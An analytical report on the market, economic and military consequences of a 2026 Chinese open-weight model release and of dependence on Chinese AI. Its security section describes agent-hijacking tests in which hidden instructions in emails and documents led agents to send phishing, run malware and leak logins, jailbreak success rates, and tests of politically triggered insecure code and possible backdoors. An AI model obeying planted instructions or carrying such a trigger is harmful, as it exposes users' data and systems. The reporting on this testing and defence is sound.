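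Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January 2025, erasing $593 billion of its market value, a record one-day loss for any company on Wall Street, and the Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Fortune (2025) reported that the chip designer Broadcom fell more than 19 percent and that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell more than 15 percent. Meyer put the total loss on US stocks at over $1 trillion.

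The loss didn't last. The figures for that day imply that Nvidia was worth about $2.9 trillion after the fall, and Bomey's imply that it was worth at least $5.2 trillion at its peak on 6 October 2026, almost three months after K3.

Chip shares were already falling when K3 arrived. They dropped 4.3 percent on 16 July, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends lower as chip weakness offsets solid earnings, economic data* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) linked that day's wider fall in technology shares to reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had delayed its Gemini 3.5 Pro model.

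Markets reacted to K3 on 17 July, most strongly in Asia. Indexes in South Korea and Taiwan closed down more than 6 percent and Japanese markets lost 4 percent, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). In New York, Nvidia lost only 2.21 percent and the Nasdaq 1.4 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). By that evening, the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chipmakers, was 20 percent below its June peak. It had lost about 10 percent that week, so around half of the decline came before the week of K3's launch. Analysts also cut their valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, both still unlisted, by $314 billion.

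Chip shares were then volatile. On 21 July the index rose 5.2 percent, and it was still up nearly 75 percent for the year, according to 凤凰网财经's *全线飙升* (2026). But it finished July down 21 percent, its worst month since October 2008. 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026) gives several reasons, including doubts about whether technology companies could sustain their spending, growing competition, and open models that need less hardware. One hedge fund, Situational Awareness, had to sell billions of dollars' worth of technology shares to meet its lenders' demands, and forced sales like that push prices down even when there is no news about AI.

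By 6 October, the S&P 500 had closed above 7,800 for the first time (Randall, 2026, *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time*). The biggest fall came afterwards, and no Chinese release set it off. Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value, more than $2.5 trillion, between 6 October and 20 November, which took it back to roughly where it was after the DeepSeek shock. Bomey attributes the fall to tighter credit, doubts about AI spending, a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, an accounting investigation and votes against new data centers. By 4 December, the S&P 500 was about 3 percent below its close on 16 July.

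A share price is an estimate of future profits, discounted because money later is worth less than money now:

value = Σ expected profit in year *t* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

A share price can fall because investors expect lower profits or because they demand a higher return. Neither means that the country has lost an equal amount of income. When Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, no factory closed and no worker became less productive that day. Many of its shareholders were foreign. If investors were right that AI would need fewer chips, Nvidia's customers would have kept most of the profits it lost, but those gains would be spread across thousands of companies and much harder to see in share prices. On 28 July, as chip shares tumbled, the Dow Jones index rose 1 percent, according to *Wall Street's flip from AI to less-loved stocks accelerates* (2026). That fits with gains elsewhere, although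 the article attributes the rise to good company earnings.

Investors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion about chips. TechNews 科技新報's *中國 AI 模型嚇壞華爾街* (2026) reports one investor's argument that K3 would help chipmakers and data-center builders. This is plausible because K3 itself needs a lot of hardware, and cheaper AI could increase use enough to raise total demand for chips.

A lasting fall would do real damage. Companies would pay more to raise money, some would cancel data centers, and households that felt poorer would spend less. But a canceled data center is a loss to the country only if it would have been worth building. If better software has made it unnecessary, canceling it avoids wasting money.

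### Slower productivity growth

Over decades, a country's income depends mainly on how much its workers can produce, so slower productivity growth could cost far more than lost AI profits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI adds one percentage point a year to American growth, and that a Chinese lead makes every improvement reach American firms eight months late. For as long as the delay lasted, output would be about 0.7 percent lower than without it, or about $200 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy.

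The weak step in this argument is the assumption that American firms would get leading Chinese models late. They could use such a model as soon as anyone else if its developer published the weights or sold access to it. They would be delayed only if China held the model back, Washington banned it, or they were slow to adopt it.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that benefits most from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and are eventually used in almost every industry. Spreading one takes decades and depends on having a great many ordinary engineers who can fit it to local uses. Ding (2021) contrasts this with the standard explanation of how technology changes the balance of power, in which a country dominates innovation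 in a few new, fast-growing industries and collects monopoly profits.

In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a trade-policy think tank, Ding discusses three industrial revolutions. He says the credit usually goes to industries such as British cotton textiles, German chemicals and, later, consumer electronics. In his account, Britain pulled ahead in the first revolution because its mechanics used iron machinery across many trades. Germany led in chemicals in the second, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardized parts through its factories. Japan later did so well in electronics that many Americans expected it to overtake them. Ding says it never did because computers spread further through the American economy.

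If Ding is right, how well American firms use AI, such as a parts supplier in Ohio, would matter more than whether K3 beat every American model. Those firms could even use K3. Each one that switched to it from OpenAI would reduce OpenAI's sales but still count towards the spread of AI through the American economy.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will follow the same pattern. Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the United States differed from Germany and Japan in other ways besides its engineers, such as the size of its home market. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because a firm can rent a model over the internet without rebuilding its factory, although reorganizing work around the model still takes time. If adoption takes two years instead of thirty, an eight-month lead is a much larger share of the adoption period.

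A developer can also restrict its best model to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Software companies without access could not have matched Mozilla's month of bug fixes by training more engineers. AI that speeds up AI research might also make an early lead grow, an effect that had no close equivalent with machine tools.

These objections suggest that invention matters more for AI than it did in Ding's cases, but adoption still matters a great deal. His theory is only partly reassuring for the United States, since China could also win on adoption.

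### Which country uses AI more

Beijing's push to spread AI through the economy may not work. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. He calls this a "diffusion deficit", according to ChinaTalk, and thinks a rising country with this problem is less likely to keep rising than its inventions suggest.

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares several surveys of AI use in the two countries and finds that they contradict each other. In a July 2024 survey by SAS and Coleman Parkes, 83 percent of Chinese organizations and 65 percent of American ones said they were using generative AI, but the Americans were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. A March 2025 McKinsey survey found about equal use in Greater China and North America. Both surveys are old by AI standards. They also count a company as a user whether its staff draft emails with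 a chatbot or agents handle its accounts, though the effects on productivity would be very different.

The clearest signs from 2026 concern the supply of AI rather than its effect on productivity. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released a model called LongCat 2.0 in June, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used on OpenRouter, Gul reports. If a delivery company can build a model that good, Chinese firms are unlikely to be short of AI to adopt. But the ranking measures only how much people use the model, not whether Meituan delivers more meals per worker. Similarly, DoorDash's choice of models shows an American firm adopting AI from both countries and cutting its costs, but it doesn't show how much more the firm produces.

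Mozilla's bug fixes are closer to a measured productivity effect, but they come from one task at one company. A national advantage would have to appear in output per worker across many industries. There is no good evidence yet that AI has given the United States or China such an advantage.

### Talent and follow-on industries

Researchers tend to go where they can work with the best models, the most compute and other good researchers. If those were in China, fewer Chinese scientists would move to the United States, and some who had moved would go home. But talent is also a cause of leadership. Constantin reports that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy for K3. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. If Khosla is right, the United States is losing talent while it still has the lead, and keeping the lead would not be enough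 to stop the loss.

New industries could also grow around Chinese models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models make it cheap to deploy AI in factories, logistics networks and robots. A factory that uses AI produces data about real machines, which can help improve the next model. China could then build a lead in industrial AI that American companies would struggle to match, even with access to the same weights. Because this lead would depend more on China's many factories than on having the best general model, China could gain it while its models were still months behind.

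Chipmaking is the follow-on industry with the most money at stake. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4 percent on the Monday after K3's launch. If the leading models came from China and ran best on Chinese hardware, customers elsewhere might start buying that hardware instead of Nvidia's. American export controls already cause part of this loss by leaving Chinese chipmakers with customers they might not have won otherwise.

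## Dependence on Chinese models

American companies can become dependent on Chinese models even while American ones are better, because much of their work doesn't need the best model. Countries with few AI developers of their own could become more dependent than American companies. Beijing might then be able to pressure these users, spy on them or influence what they read. How much it could do depends mostly on who runs the model.

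### Proliferation

Some people call the spread of Chinese models "proliferation," a term from arms control that usually refers to more countries getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Governments can slow the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, but model weights are files that are easy to copy. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing can take back copies of K3's weights, which Moonshot published in July 2026. Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that developers anywhere could then use, copy, modify and distribute them.

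Most of the users also do ordinary work. DoorDash threatens nobody by giving its lighter tasks to a Chinese model.

The comparison fits hacking better. In August 2026, Z.ai said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which competes with these models, warned that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape." *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, which quotes the warning, suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing K3's poor results in the American and British hacking tests. But safeguards are a weak defense once the weights are public, because users can remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. They may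 not need to with GLM-5.2, which CAISI found refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack.

A criminal would get the same help from an equally capable American open-weight model, so the worry about criminal use is an objection to publishing the weights of dangerous models from any country. It also conflicts with the fear that Beijing will control the users of Chinese AI, because a developer has less power over users when they can copy its model freely.

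### How many people use Chinese models

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. The Chinese total had passed the American one only in the summer of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million downloads, about four-fifths of the Chinese total.

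Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same small model every night for a software test adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and gives it to 50,000 employees adds one. This method inflates the counts of small models most. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads between them, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Hugging Face's count also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope.

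Developers often train an open-weight model further for a specific purpose and publish the result. Lambert and Brand found that China's share of the models underlying these new versions rose from 10 percent in November 2023 to 70 percent in February 2026. This is better evidence that people are building on Chinese models, but it leaves out versions that companies don't publish.

Traffic figures come mostly from the marketplace OpenRouter. In the week ending 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The six Chinese models in the top nine handled 111 trillion of them, and the three American models handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

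In July 2026, American companies sent about 58 percent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models, three times the share in mid-January, according to a chart published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The share was below 10 percent in early 2025.

These figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a large cloud company, and people who use chatbot apps. They are also a poor guide to spending. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that open-weight models from all countries handled 78 percent of tokens in late November, while closed models accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. Agents explain much of the volume, because they resend their instructions and files to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agent contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026)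 reports that seven Chinese developers accounted for 83 percent of open-weight tokens over the year.

Some American companies have switched completely to Chinese models. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, mainly to save money, according to another Wallstreetcn article, *便宜又能打！* (2026). The same article reports that GLM-5.2 was adopted faster than any other model that year on Vercel, an American company that hosts software for developers. Its daily tokens there grew about 27-fold in its first full week. On LaunchLemonade, a platform for building agents in regulated industries, GLM-5.2 reached the top five, but Claude and ChatGPT still ranked higher.

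Researchers are another large group of users. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers about language models and found that Chinese families made up 60.5 percent of open-weight use among papers that used a single model family. Qwen also appeared in 62.1 percent of the 2026 papers that used several families, but those papers often compare many models, so including Qwen doesn't mean the researchers relied on it.

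A famous model can also have few users. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had less than 5 percent as many Hugging Face downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss had in its first month.

### From use to dependence

These numbers point to a national danger only if several other things are also true. Switching away from the Chinese model must be expensive. Its developer must be able to cut users off, change what they get, or monitor what they do. Beijing must be able to make the developer do so, and must expect to gain more from it than it loses in customers and trust. Beijing's power over Chinese companies is the easiest of these conditions to accept. Whether the others hold depends on how users get the model.

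| Arrangement | What Beijing could withhold | What it could alter | What it could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights, run at home | Later versions | The weights, but only before the download | Nothing directly, unless other software sends data out |
| Service run from China | The whole service, at once | The model, at any time | Every request, with any files attached |
| Chinese chips, cloud and models together | New chips, parts, updates and later models; also the cloud, if a Chinese company runs it | Any part that takes Chinese updates | Everything on a Chinese-run cloud; much less if the customer runs it |

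The invented firm from the earlier example pays an American cloud company $1 million a year to run a Chinese open-weight model, instead of paying an American developer $10 million. If Beijing banned all further releases, the firm's model would keep working as before. Over the following year it would fall behind newer models, and the firm would have to decide whether a better one was worth another $9 million a year. Beijing's leverage is therefore at most about $9 million a year plus the cost of switching, and probably less, because the firm could wait for a cheaper alternative.

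If the firm had bought the service from China, Beijing could stop it overnight. The firm would lose business until it found a replacement, but the replacement might be the same model on an American cloud. Lindy's move away from Claude suggests that some firms can change suppliers quickly, and they can presumably leave a Chinese model as easily as they adopted it. Switching would be harder if thousands of firms had to do it in the same week, since American data centers might not have room for all of them. It would also be harder if Chinese competition had already driven the American alternatives out of business.

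Spying is the more serious problem with a service run from China. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party charged in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that DeepSeek's app "siphons data back" to China. Any online service receives its users' requests, so the dispute is mainly about what happens to them afterwards. Agents increase the risk of spying. A person might paste a paragraph into a chatbot, but a coding agent may send large parts of a company's software, along with whatever it finds while working. A Chinese-run service could collect trade secrets from this data without hacking.

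However, OpenRouter's figures don't measure how much data goes to China. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, so a token counted as "DeepSeek" may never leave the United States. The hosts' shares would be more useful than the models' shares for judging the danger of spying.

### The whole package and Huawei

A country that buys Chinese chips, cloud services and models together is more like a telephone company that buys Huawei's 5G equipment. The company needs software updates and spare parts for years, and its customers' communications pass through the equipment. Replacing the equipment means visiting thousands of sites. American officials feared that Beijing could order Huawei to spy on or disrupt these networks, even if it had never done so.

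Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need its developer in this way, and can often replace the model by changing a few lines of software and repeating some tests. But a model is harder to trust than a phone network in one respect. Engineers can read the source code of ordinary software, if the supplier lets them, and work out what each part does. They can't work this out just by reading the billions of numbers in a model, so publishing those numbers doesn't reveal everything the model might do.

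Chinese companies are assembling such a package. Feng reports that Alibaba's cloud division made K3 compatible with a system built on its own Zhenwu M890 chips, and that a computing platform using Huawei's Ascend 910C chips can also run it. A customer could still run K3 on Nvidia chips, so the model alone doesn't tie anyone to Chinese hardware. But switching away would be much more expensive for a government that had filled its data centers with Huawei chips. For now, China's small output of advanced chips limits how many such packages it can sell.

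*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to air power. A country that buys fighter jets but can't design them always relies on a foreign partner, and one that borrows another country's airfields can lose access to them. The paper proposes measuring independence by the share of a country's computing power and frontier models that it controls itself. The United States would score very high on this measure even if half its start-ups used DeepSeek, because it could fall back on its own models and chips. Many smaller countries would have no such fallback. The United States would then lose indirectly, through allies that hesitated to oppose China because they needed its AI.

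### Security and censorship tests

Chinese models could also harm users without any order from Beijing. One danger is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. According to NIST, a hijacked agent could send out its user's private data or download and run malicious code.

In 2025, CAISI tested how easily agents based on three DeepSeek models could be hijacked in a simulated environment. It reported that agents based on the most secure of the three, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with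 8 percent for the American models.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model, delivered through emails, calendar events and documents. For each scenario, it kept the attack that had worked best in trial runs. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task and one delivery method.

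CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but tested the American ones with the extra protections their developers provide to the public. That is a fair comparison of what a customer gets by default. A company that runs GLM-5.2 itself could add its own protections, and Z.ai's online service might behave differently.

The results for R1-0528 are therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general, including some of the newest. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's capability and cost, and UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability and safeguards but not its resistance to hijacking.

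Any criminal can send a malicious email to a model that is easy to hijack, so this weakness doesn't give Beijing special access. It is a good reason not to let such a model read a company's mail, whichever country the model comes from.

Censorship is more clearly connected to the Chinese government. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports rates of 12 percent in Chinese and 5 percent in English for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

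In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions and measured what share of party talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. The two sets of scores aren't comparable, but language made a large difference in both. An American company using the model in English to sort invoices would probably never notice the censorship. For a school using it to teach Chinese-speaking students about Taiwan, the bias could be a problem, and moving the model to an American server wouldn't remove it because it is in the weights.

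### Insecure code and hidden backdoors

The most worrying test result comes from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code and added details irrelevant to the task, such as who the code was for. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, led to significantly less secure code.

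The study ran 30,250 tests, using 50 coding tasks, 121 variations in the added details and five attempts at each combination, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. It rated the code's vulnerability from 1 to 5. Without the added details, R1's code had flaws in 19 percent of tests, compared with 16 percent for a Western open-weight model, Lawfare reports. When CrowdStrike told R1 that it was working on an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2 percent, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*.

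Headlines described this as an increase of up to 50 percent, which can be misread as meaning that half the code was unsafe. Each variation had 250 attempts, so 27.2 percent means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the usual rate. One high result among 121 variations could be partly luck, but luck is a weaker explanation for why several topics that the Communist Party considers sensitive had the same effect.

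CrowdStrike's experiment can't show whether DeepSeek planted the flaws, because it measured what the model did and not why. A backdoor is behavior that someone deliberately hides in a model and can trigger with a secret signal. A saboteur would want it to work nearly every time and to be hard to discover, but this effect was weak and appeared in response to some of the first words a suspicious American would try. DeepSeek had trained R1 to treat these subjects differently, and the worse code could be an accidental result of that training.

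It also can't rule out a real backdoor. If the signal were four particular words from a list of 10,000, there would be 10,000⁴, or ten million billion, possible signals, and a tester trying 121 of them would almost certainly miss it. Good results in CAISI's hijacking and censorship tests wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, since CAISI wasn't looking for secret signals.

A company can still protect itself without knowing whether a model has a backdoor. It can scan the code the model writes for flaws, as it should with any model, and run agents on machines that can't reach the internet or sensitive files. These precautions are much more practical with a downloaded model than with a service run from China, but they are expensive enough that a small company in a hurry may skip them. A power station would be sensible to avoid the risk by using another model.

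### Does China need the best model?

Nathan Picarsic and Emily de La Bruyère, senior fellows at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, think that Americans worry too much about whose model is best. In *China Could Win AI Fight* (Daily Caller, October 2025), they argue that China is trying to spread its technology cheaply until the world's AI runs in a Chinese "ecosystem." Subsidies and a protected home market help Chinese companies win on price. Once people use Chinese platforms for everything from software to manufacturing, they predict, those platforms will favor Chinese drones, robotaxis and other products. Beijing will then have access to data from around the world and power over how people use it, including how social media feeds rank information.

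The first part of this argument has held up well. Chinese models gained a very large share of open-weight use over the following year, while American models stayed ahead in capability. The later steps are much less certain. Many of the examples are companies that run a service or sell hardware, such as ByteDance, Temu and the drone maker DJI. ByteDance controls what its apps show people, but Alibaba has no such control over a copy of Qwen running on someone else's computer.

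Open weights also make it easier for customers to leave. In January 2025, Meta's Llama models handled 37.4 percent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, according to Lambert and Brand. By August, they had disappeared from the figures, which cover only each month's ten most-used models. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6 percent in June 2025 to 31.1 percent the following January, while Xiaomi's rose from nothing to 27.2 percent in about a month. These changes suggest that even the most popular supplier has little lasting hold on its users. But most of the later changes were from one Chinese supplier to another, so China as a whole has kept its users.

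Picarsic and de La Bruyère could reply that influence doesn't require control of each copy. Developers who learn on Qwen may build tools that suit it, and Chinese companies could make their next models work best on Chinese chips. They could also stop publishing weights once enough customers expected them. These are reasonable concerns about the future, but they involve a gradual loss of influence, whereas Picarsic and de La Bruyère argued that Beijing would gain something closer to command.

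Their remedy also depends on open models. They want Washington to protect the American market from Chinese technology and encourage American companies to publish their own models for others to build on. That could win back users. But if open weights give a supplier as little power as Meta's experience suggests, the United States would gain less control over the world's AI than they hope, and its main gain would be a good fallback.

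### American open-weight models

The United States already has fallback models, though its options are weaker among the largest ones. The fallbacks include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron, IBM's Granite and Olmo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Amazon added Ergo in December 2026.

Some American open models are popular. By May 2026, the larger version of gpt-oss had 37.8 million downloads, about six times as many as any other model of its size in Lambert and Brand's count. Nemotron 3 Super also started unusually well. But in the next size class up, which includes DeepSeek's and Moonshot's main models, the only American entries in the top ten were two versions of a Llama model from 2024. Lambert and Brand, who want more investment in open models, found that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in late 2024 and stayed ahead through January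 2026.

They also found that China's lead in quality was smaller than its lead in use. This makes sense if switching is easy, because most people will then choose the best free model even when it is only slightly better. An American developer could then win many of them back without being far ahead. Until an American free model takes the lead, a company that worries about Beijing can run gpt-oss or Nemotron on its own machines and accept somewhat worse results on its hardest tasks, or pay more for a closed American model.

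## What the American military would lose

The Pentagon can refuse to use Chinese models, so it is less likely than American companies to come to depend on them. Its main worry is an opponent with better models than its own. The United States would lose a war or an ally as a result only if the Chinese military turned the better models into systems that soldiers or hackers could use, and fielded enough of them. Those systems would also have to change what happens in battle enough to shift the balance of power.

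This argument holds up best for hacking. It is weaker for drones, even though they are the usual example.

### The case for alarm

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that American companies should slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. He warned that if they lost the lead, Chinese projects would be able to "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones.

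Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the most dramatic version of this loss in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects hacking that could cripple much of an opponent's military, swarms of autonomous drones, new weapons of mass destruction, and missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Robot factories would let the leading country outproduce everyone else. Because AI would do much of the research and building, the leader could skip much of the slow process of buying weapons.

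In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China's manufacturing and defense industry is more than twice as large as America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. He concluded that China might be far better placed to exploit powerful AI. The United States can't expect to outbuild China soon, so it needs better technology to make up the difference. If China also had better AI, the United States would be behind in both quantity and quality.

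A lead of a few months could be enough for some purposes. In the Stanford FSI discussion *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra put the American lead at six to nine months and said that this "really matters" for hacking. He thought the lead would be about 18 months if Chinese companies couldn't distill American models. Anthropic expects a government to field some capabilities within weeks, including targeting, hacking and drone coordination.

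The time it takes to field a system matters a great deal here. Suppose China gets a better model *L* months before the United States, and that the two militaries need *C* and *U* months to put it into service. Chinese forces then have the better system for

*L* + *U* − *C* months

If China's models are eight months ahead and each side needs one month to put a new model to use, as might be realistic for hacking, China keeps the full eight-month lead. If a drone program takes China 30 months and the United States 20, American forces get the system two months earlier (8 + 20 − 30 = −2), despite having the worse laboratories. When fielding takes years, ordinary differences in how quickly two militaries buy equipment can outweigh a lead of several months in models.

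### The missing steps

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning and calls it an "incomplete link chain," a term from competitive debating for an argument that skips steps between a cause and a disaster. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a small advantage in a model becomes military domination. He asks whether the advantage is big enough to beat the other side's countermeasures, whether China can deploy it at scale, and whether it will survive the next American release. His example of a gap that would matter is one where China could hack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover.

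Skipped steps matter because the doubts about each one compound. If the four steps from a better model to a new balance of power were independent and each 70 percent likely, all four would happen only about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). In practice the steps are related, since a military that is good at fielding new systems is probably good at using them too, so the true figure would be higher. Amodei's warning was also just one sentence in an essay about something else. Someone could still fill in the steps it skipped, which isn't hard for some uses of AI.

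| Use | What a better model might add | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws that others have missed | Turning a break-in into an effect in battle at the right moment |
| Autonomous drones | Better navigation, targeting and coordination | Turning a better frontier model into a better drone |
| Intelligence and planning | Faster sorting of data and choice of targets | Turning more strikes into victory |
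| Weapons research | Faster design and analysis | Testing and building what the model designs |

### Hacking

Anthropic's *2028* paper describes what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had developed a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview before an American one did. Mythos Preview can find software flaws by itself and combine several of them into one attack. In that scenario, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access instead of partners such as Mozilla, and could have used the model to break further into critical American infrastructure.

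An invented example shows why it matters which side gets the stronger model first. Suppose a widely used program has 100 serious flaws. A stronger model finds 60 of them, and a weaker one finds 20 of those 60. If the defender has the stronger model, it can fix all 60, including the 20 the attacker can find. If the attacker has the stronger model, the defender fixes 20, and the attacker still has 40 that nobody else knows about. If both have the stronger model, the defender can fix everything the attacker can find, but the fixes protect only computers whose owners install them. Equal models are much safer for a browser, which updates itself, than for a power station that can't easily shut down its equipment to install updates. Attackers who break in during a short lead may also leave themselves a hidden way back.

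The counterfactual assumes that the Chinese government would get early access to the model. According to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), two House committees found that people associated with a Chinese military cyber intelligence unit had made several visits to the headquarters of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), a leading developer. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not report what the visitors discussed. But Beijing has enough power over Chinese companies that it could probably get access even without such a channel.

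The main objection is that defenders can use the same tools. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and others urged organizations in an open letter to use a "defenders' window" to fix weaknesses that had built up for years, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. Intelligence agencies made a similar appeal in a joint warning, described in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Using AI for defense works best when the defenders' models are at least as good as the attackers'. They would not be if China led, so the objection is weaker for a Chinese lead of a year than for one of a month.

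The United States could also make up for worse models by running more copies of them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and argues that it could supply more AI workers to the military as well as the economy. On some tasks, this would help a lot. In the simulated network attack by the American and British testers, K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in nine attempts is

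1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.61

That is about as good as a single attempt by the best American models, which succeeded six or seven times out of ten. But failed attempts can alert the target. More attempts also don't help with a task the model can't do, and K3 couldn't take full control of a target program.

Even with the better model, using a hacked network to win a battle is difficult. A commander planning an invasion needs a particular radar or port to fail at a particular hour, while a spy can steal documents whenever they become available. The defender may have fixed the flaw by then or may have a backup, and the attacker can't fully rehearse without revealing the access. China doesn't need an AI lead to try. American agencies warned in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had already got into the networks of energy, water and transport companies to prepare for a possible conflict. A better model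 would let them break in faster and in more places.

### Cryptography

It also matters who is first to find weaknesses in cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government beforehand and are keeping their methods private. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

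These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to replace the affected methods rather than change some code, as they could for an ordinary software flaw. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to move their own systems to the new standards several years from now, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027. A military would probably need longer, because its radios, satellites and weapons are harder to update than a company's servers.

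If a Chinese laboratory had made the discovery first, Beijing could have kept it secret and worked on exploiting it while the United States saw less reason to hurry. It might also have been able to read encrypted messages intercepted in earlier years, which no later change of method can protect. How much it could have read depends on how serious the weaknesses are, and the companies haven't disclosed that. Some weaknesses only bring an attack closer to being practical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes using Mythos Preview to find a new attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, and it doesn't affect any system in use.

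Since two companies found weaknesses separately, the discoveries probably came more from their models' general ability than from luck. Other developers are likely to make similar discoveries once their models are good enough, so the finder's advantage might last about as long as the lag between models. A lag of six to nine months would allow a great deal of spying. The other side could also use that time to prepare, but only if it knew it needed to.

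### What the Chinese military is doing

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its plan for AI "intelligentization." Its earlier goals were mechanization (acquiring modern vehicles, ships and aircraft) and informatization (connecting them through computer networks). It now wants AI to take over more of its operations and decisions. Anthropic writes that Chinese strategists see this as a way to catch up with the American military and eventually surpass it.

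The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that the PLA is trying to buy or develop drone swarms that can find and attack targets by themselves, small robots that can latch onto enemy satellites and disable them, and systems to support commanders' decisions. The PLA is also investing in underwater vehicles and sensors, with the long-term aim of tracking American submarines worldwide.

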